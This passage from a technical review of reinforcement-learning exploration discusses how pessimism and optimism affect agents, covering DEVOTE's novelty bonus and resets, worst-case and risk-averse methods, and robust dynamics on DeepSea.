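TOP has a more basic problem with hard exploration. Its bandit learns from changes in reward, but an agent in Montezuma's Revenge scores zero in every episode until it finds the key. Until then, the feedback is always zero, so the bandit can't learn which setting is better. It can fine-tune an agent that already earns some reward, but it has no basis for increasing exploration when the agent earns none.

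Later methods separate the choices that TOP links. *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) gives the actor and the critic separate settings, so the critic can stay pessimistic while the actor explores. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes "pessimism annealing", in which the actor starts with an optimistic shift that gradually disappears. Song and colleagues' schedule moves in the opposite direction because it is meant to limit early losses, whereas pessimism annealing is meant to gather informative data quickly.

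### DEVOTE

Diaz-Bone and colleagues observe that optimism about values should work in deep learning but is unreliable. They trace this to three separate failures and combine a remedy for each in DEVOTE.

DEVOTE measures novelty with a fixed random function g. Another network, the corrector c, learns to cancel g on the states and actions that the agent has tried. What remains,

novelty(s,a) = |g(s,a) + c(s,a)|

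is close to zero for familiar actions and should stay large elsewhere. Random network distillation uses the same principle, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out.

The novelty can vanish in places the agent has never visited. Researchers usually take g from a randomly initialised neural network, which is often almost a straight line over the range of the data. A corrector that cancels a straight line at a few points also cancels it everywhere in between. DEVOTE instead builds g from random waves, with a length scale that sets how quickly they vary. On eight standard prediction datasets, the wave-based version assigned higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar input that it predicted badly than to a familiar one 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the usual random network and 73 percent for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The ensemble ranked errors by size more accurately,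 so the waves give a better signal of where to explore but not a better estimate of error in general.

Another failure occurs when the agent carries uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. In the usual design, one network learns the task's value and cancels g at the same time. The random function then acts like an extra reward of γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a). With γ = 0.998, g = −0.6 for the current action and 0.8 for the next, the agent sees a reward of 1.4 that does not exist. DEVOTE gives the jobs to three networks: one learns the task's value from real rewards, the corrector cancels g, and the last adds up the novelty that lies ahead:

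future novelty(s,a) = γ × average of (novelty + future novelty) at the next state and action

With γ = 0.998, a novelty of 1 40 steps away contributes 0.92 to the score, so the agent can set out on a long route through familiar states. With γ = 0.9, the same novelty would contribute 0.015.

The remaining failure is that the networks stop adapting. Exploring a region removes its novelty, so the training target keeps moving. Networks that train on a moving target for a long time gradually lose the ability to follow it, and many of their neurons become almost inactive. DEVOTE counters this by moving the weights of some of its networks halfway toward new random values every 250,000 steps. It resets only the parts that handle exploration, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent without resets stayed in the part it had already explored,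 while one with resets continued into the other corridor.

Like OAC, DEVOTE has two actors. One maximises the estimated task value and is the intended final policy. The other maximises task value plus present and future novelty, and it takes all the actions during training.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four methods built on the same version of SAC: SAC itself, random network distillation, a form of posterior sampling, and SOMBRL, which rewards the agent for visiting states where its learned model of the dynamics is uncertain. They ran each method five times per task. On the three tasks with no reward, they scored each method by the share of the state space that the agent visited.

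| Task | What the agent had to do | Steps | Result for DEVOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 50 × 50 | Visit as many cells as possible | 500,000 | Level with the best competitor |
| Spiral maze | Find its way out from the centre | 5 million | Best |
| Cheetah | Reach many different velocities | 5 million | Best |
| AntMaze | Walk around a wall to a goal | 40 million | Best |
| PickAndPlace | Lift a cube and take it to a target | 40 million | Best |

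The competitors' results were inconsistent. Random network distillation beat SAC on DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in the spiral maze, where posterior sampling did well. SOMBRL was the steadiest and beat SAC on all three tasks without reward. It is the only competitor whose optimism concerns transitions. Its designers trained it on simulated experience from its model, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained it on real experience.

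AntMaze and PickAndPlace test whether an agent can explore while still pursuing its task. In AntMaze, the reward at each step depends on how fast the robot moves towards the goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. To get around it, the robot has to forgo reward for a while before it can collect a reward of 2,500 at the goal. Only DEVOTE and random network distillation solved this task. In PickAndPlace, the agent earns reward for lifting the cube but gets no hint about where to take it. Random network distillation explored less than plain SAC on this task.

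When Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the remedies one at a time, resets mattered most in the spiral maze, while the wave-based function and separate networks mattered most on Cheetah. On DeepSea, the choice of random function mattered little because the agent receives a separate label for each cell, and almost any random function can distinguish them. DeepSea is therefore a good test of long-range planning but provides little evidence about how well an agent recognises novelty in images.

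The comparison gives DEVOTE one advantage, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose its length scale for each task according to how well the agent explored. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah, and the wrong choice reduced coverage considerably. Someone with a new task would have to run a similar search. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also note that they have no theoretical guarantee and have not tried DEVOTE on images, so it has not yet been shown to work on Montezuma's Revenge.

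DEVOTE also drops the minimum of two critics. Its task critic predicts a distribution over values, and the network keeps its internal signals at a steady scale. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found this design more resistant to overestimation, and they cite earlier evidence that a pessimistic target can reduce performance in similar networks. If other methods can control overestimation, the underexploration that Ciosek and colleagues described is an avoidable side effect of taking the minimum. It might still be hard to avoid in robust methods, which are pessimistic by design.

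### Training for the worst outcome

Some researchers have deliberately made agents pessimistic and found that they learned badly. The earliest case goes back to a version of Q-learning that Heger proposed in 1994, which maximises the worst possible return. Q-learning is the standard method for learning the value of each action directly from experience. Cohen and Hutter, citing a survey by García and Fernández (2015), report that Gaskett tested such extreme pessimism in 2003 and found it more harmful than helpful.

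The machine example shows one reason. In the worst case, a working machine breaks at once and no repair ever succeeds. A broken machine is then worth −4 / (1 − 0.9) = −40. Running fast is worth 19 − 36 = −17 and running carefully is worth 13 − 36 = −23, so the rule selects running fast. It would select running fast even if that broke the machine 99 percent of the time and running carefully broke it only 1 percent of the time, because the rule ignores how likely each outcome is. More data cannot correct this, since a bad outcome that has happened once always remains possible.

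García and Fernández group this work with criteria that address the environment's own randomness, so the pessimism concerns returns. A robust planner with a small uncertainty set behaves quite differently, and Gaskett's result is not evidence against it. Gaskett also proposed a milder rule, which assumes that at each future step the agent has some probability of taking the worst action instead of the best. This rule guards against the agent's own mistakes and also leaves the transition kernel unchanged.

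Modern risk-averse methods are less extreme, but they can still discard the most useful data. Many improve a policy using only its worst episodes, for example the lowest tenth. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the agent succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts. The worst tenth then contains only failures. This is still true if the agent improves to 50 percent, and it gets no signal of progress until more than 90 percent of attempts succeed. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. They proposed learning from all episodes at first and gradually narrowing to the worst ones.

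This pessimism also concerns returns. Unlike an agent in a self-confirming trap, a risk-averse agent may reach the goal many times without learning anything from it. An exploration bonus would help the agent succeed more often but would not make it learn from those successes.

### Models that promise too much

If pessimism can hold exploration back, an agent with an overly optimistic model might explore better by accident. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) reports results that suggest this. It compares five kinds of model, each of which predicts the outcome of a series of actions, on seven simulated control tasks. One predicts only rewards, and the other four also predict camera images. The agent has no separate policy and searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome.

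Babaeizadeh and colleagues first had each of five agents learn from the data it collected itself. They then pooled the data from all five and trained every model on the same collection, which removed any difference in exploration and changed the rankings. On the Walker task, one model went from second-lowest, with a score of 251 on its own data, to highest, with 731 on the shared data. Another fell from first place with 645 to third with 552. In a task where the agent has to catch a ball in a cup, a model that had scored only 43 on its own data reached 910 on the shared data.

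The models that made the best use of a given dataset therefore often did not collect the best data. Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculate that some errors lead a model to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, so the agent tries them and collects better data for the next model.

Their own follow-up does not support this very well. They trained the models on low-reward data from Cheetah and tested their reward predictions in high-reward situations. The two models that performed best on this task predicted too little reward. A third clearly predicted too much, and it had scored 233 when it collected its own data, the lowest of the four models that predict images. The comparison between the two stages is also flawed because the shared dataset was five times as large as the one each agent had collected. Higher scores on it may partly reflect the extra data, though this would not explain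 why the rankings changed.

These models predict transitions, so the study is closer to the question of robustness than the work on pairs of critics. But the optimism was an unintended result of the models' errors, Babaeizadeh and colleagues judged it by predicted rewards, and no agent planned for a worst-case transition kernel.

Pacchiano and colleagues deliberately made agents optimistic about learned dynamics. They found that in deep learning, estimation error was a much bigger problem than a lack of optimism. When they reduced the error, optimistic agents matched the best methods of the time on continuous control. An agent with an inaccurate model can be optimistic about the wrong things, and more optimism then only misleads it further.

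### From offline training to online exploration

Pessimism suits an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset, but many designers want to keep training the agent after deployment. If the agent keeps its penalty for unfamiliar actions, it mostly repeats the behaviour in the dataset. Removing the penalty all at once is also risky, because the network's value estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable. The actor will shift toward actions whose values are overestimated, and the agent may lose good behaviour as a result.

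Most deep methods apply pessimism to values, but methods such as MOReL apply it to transitions by building a penalty into a learned model.

A natural remedy is to separate the policy that explores from the final policy the designer wants, as OAC and DEVOTE do. The final policy can then stay pessimistic and learn from the data the exploring policy collects. Suppose that after offline training the critics value X at 8 and 10, and Y at 9.0 and 9.2. The exploring policy tries X. The final policy, still as pessimistic as before, switches to X if the new data bring both estimates of X to about 9.6, and stays with Y if they bring them to 8.5.

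OAC and DEVOTE both learn from scratch in their published tests, so they show that the separation is workable but not how well it would preserve skills from offline training. The separation also does not protect the robot from damage, because the exploring policy acts in the real environment and a fall is harmful whichever policy caused it. OAC limits the distance between the policies, which reduces this danger somewhat. DEVOTE has no such limit, so its exploring actor can go wherever it predicts something new.

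### Robust dynamics on a hard-exploration task

The most direct evidence about pessimism over transitions still comes from small problems. In RiverSwim, a low quantile kept the agent at the start, while in FrozenLake, moderate caution helped. Derman and colleagues' robust rover never reached its goal without an exploration term, although the extreme uncertainty set may have caused this failure. Curi and colleagues combined optimism with a worst-case adversary on larger control tasks, but those tasks do not require a long series of unrewarded steps to reach the reward.

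None of these studies trains an agent with an uncertainty set over transitions on DeepSea or Montezuma's Revenge. The methods that Diaz-Bone and colleagues compare against are all neutral or optimistic, and the pessimism in the work on OAC and TOP concerns values rather than transitions. The missing experiment would compare a robust agent with and without an exploration bonus on a task where the reward is hard to find.

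DeepSea would be a convenient place to start because one can calculate what a robust agent should do there. In the 50 × 50 grid, the treasure is worth 1 and each move to the right costs 0.0002. With a total-variation ball of radius ρ around each move, the worst kernel pushes the agent off the path with probability ρ at every step, and a single push puts the treasure out of reach. The agent must therefore make 49 moves without being pushed off. Always moving left has a value of 0, while heading for the treasure has a robust value of about 0.60 when ρ = 0.01 and only about 0.004 when ρ = 0.1. The value becomes negative when ρ exceeds roughly 0.12.

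The radius therefore determines what the experiment would measure. If ρ is 0.2, moving left is the right policy for a robust agent and an exploration bonus could only waste episodes, but if ρ is 0.01, moving left is a mistake that exploration should correct. Researchers who tried only large radii could easily mistake the correct response to the uncertainty set for poor exploration.

Lu and colleagues' method fits this test quite well. A cell off the path has a robust value of zero, since the agent can move left from there at no cost, so support shift should not prevent the method from learning. For larger problems, *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models* (2025) offers a possible design. It computes optimistic and pessimistic values over a known set of models and uses both to direct the agent towards uncertain or promising actions. Montezuma's Revenge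 would be much harder, because the agent sees the game only as images and the designer would first need a set of plausible models that covers even rooms the agent has never entered.
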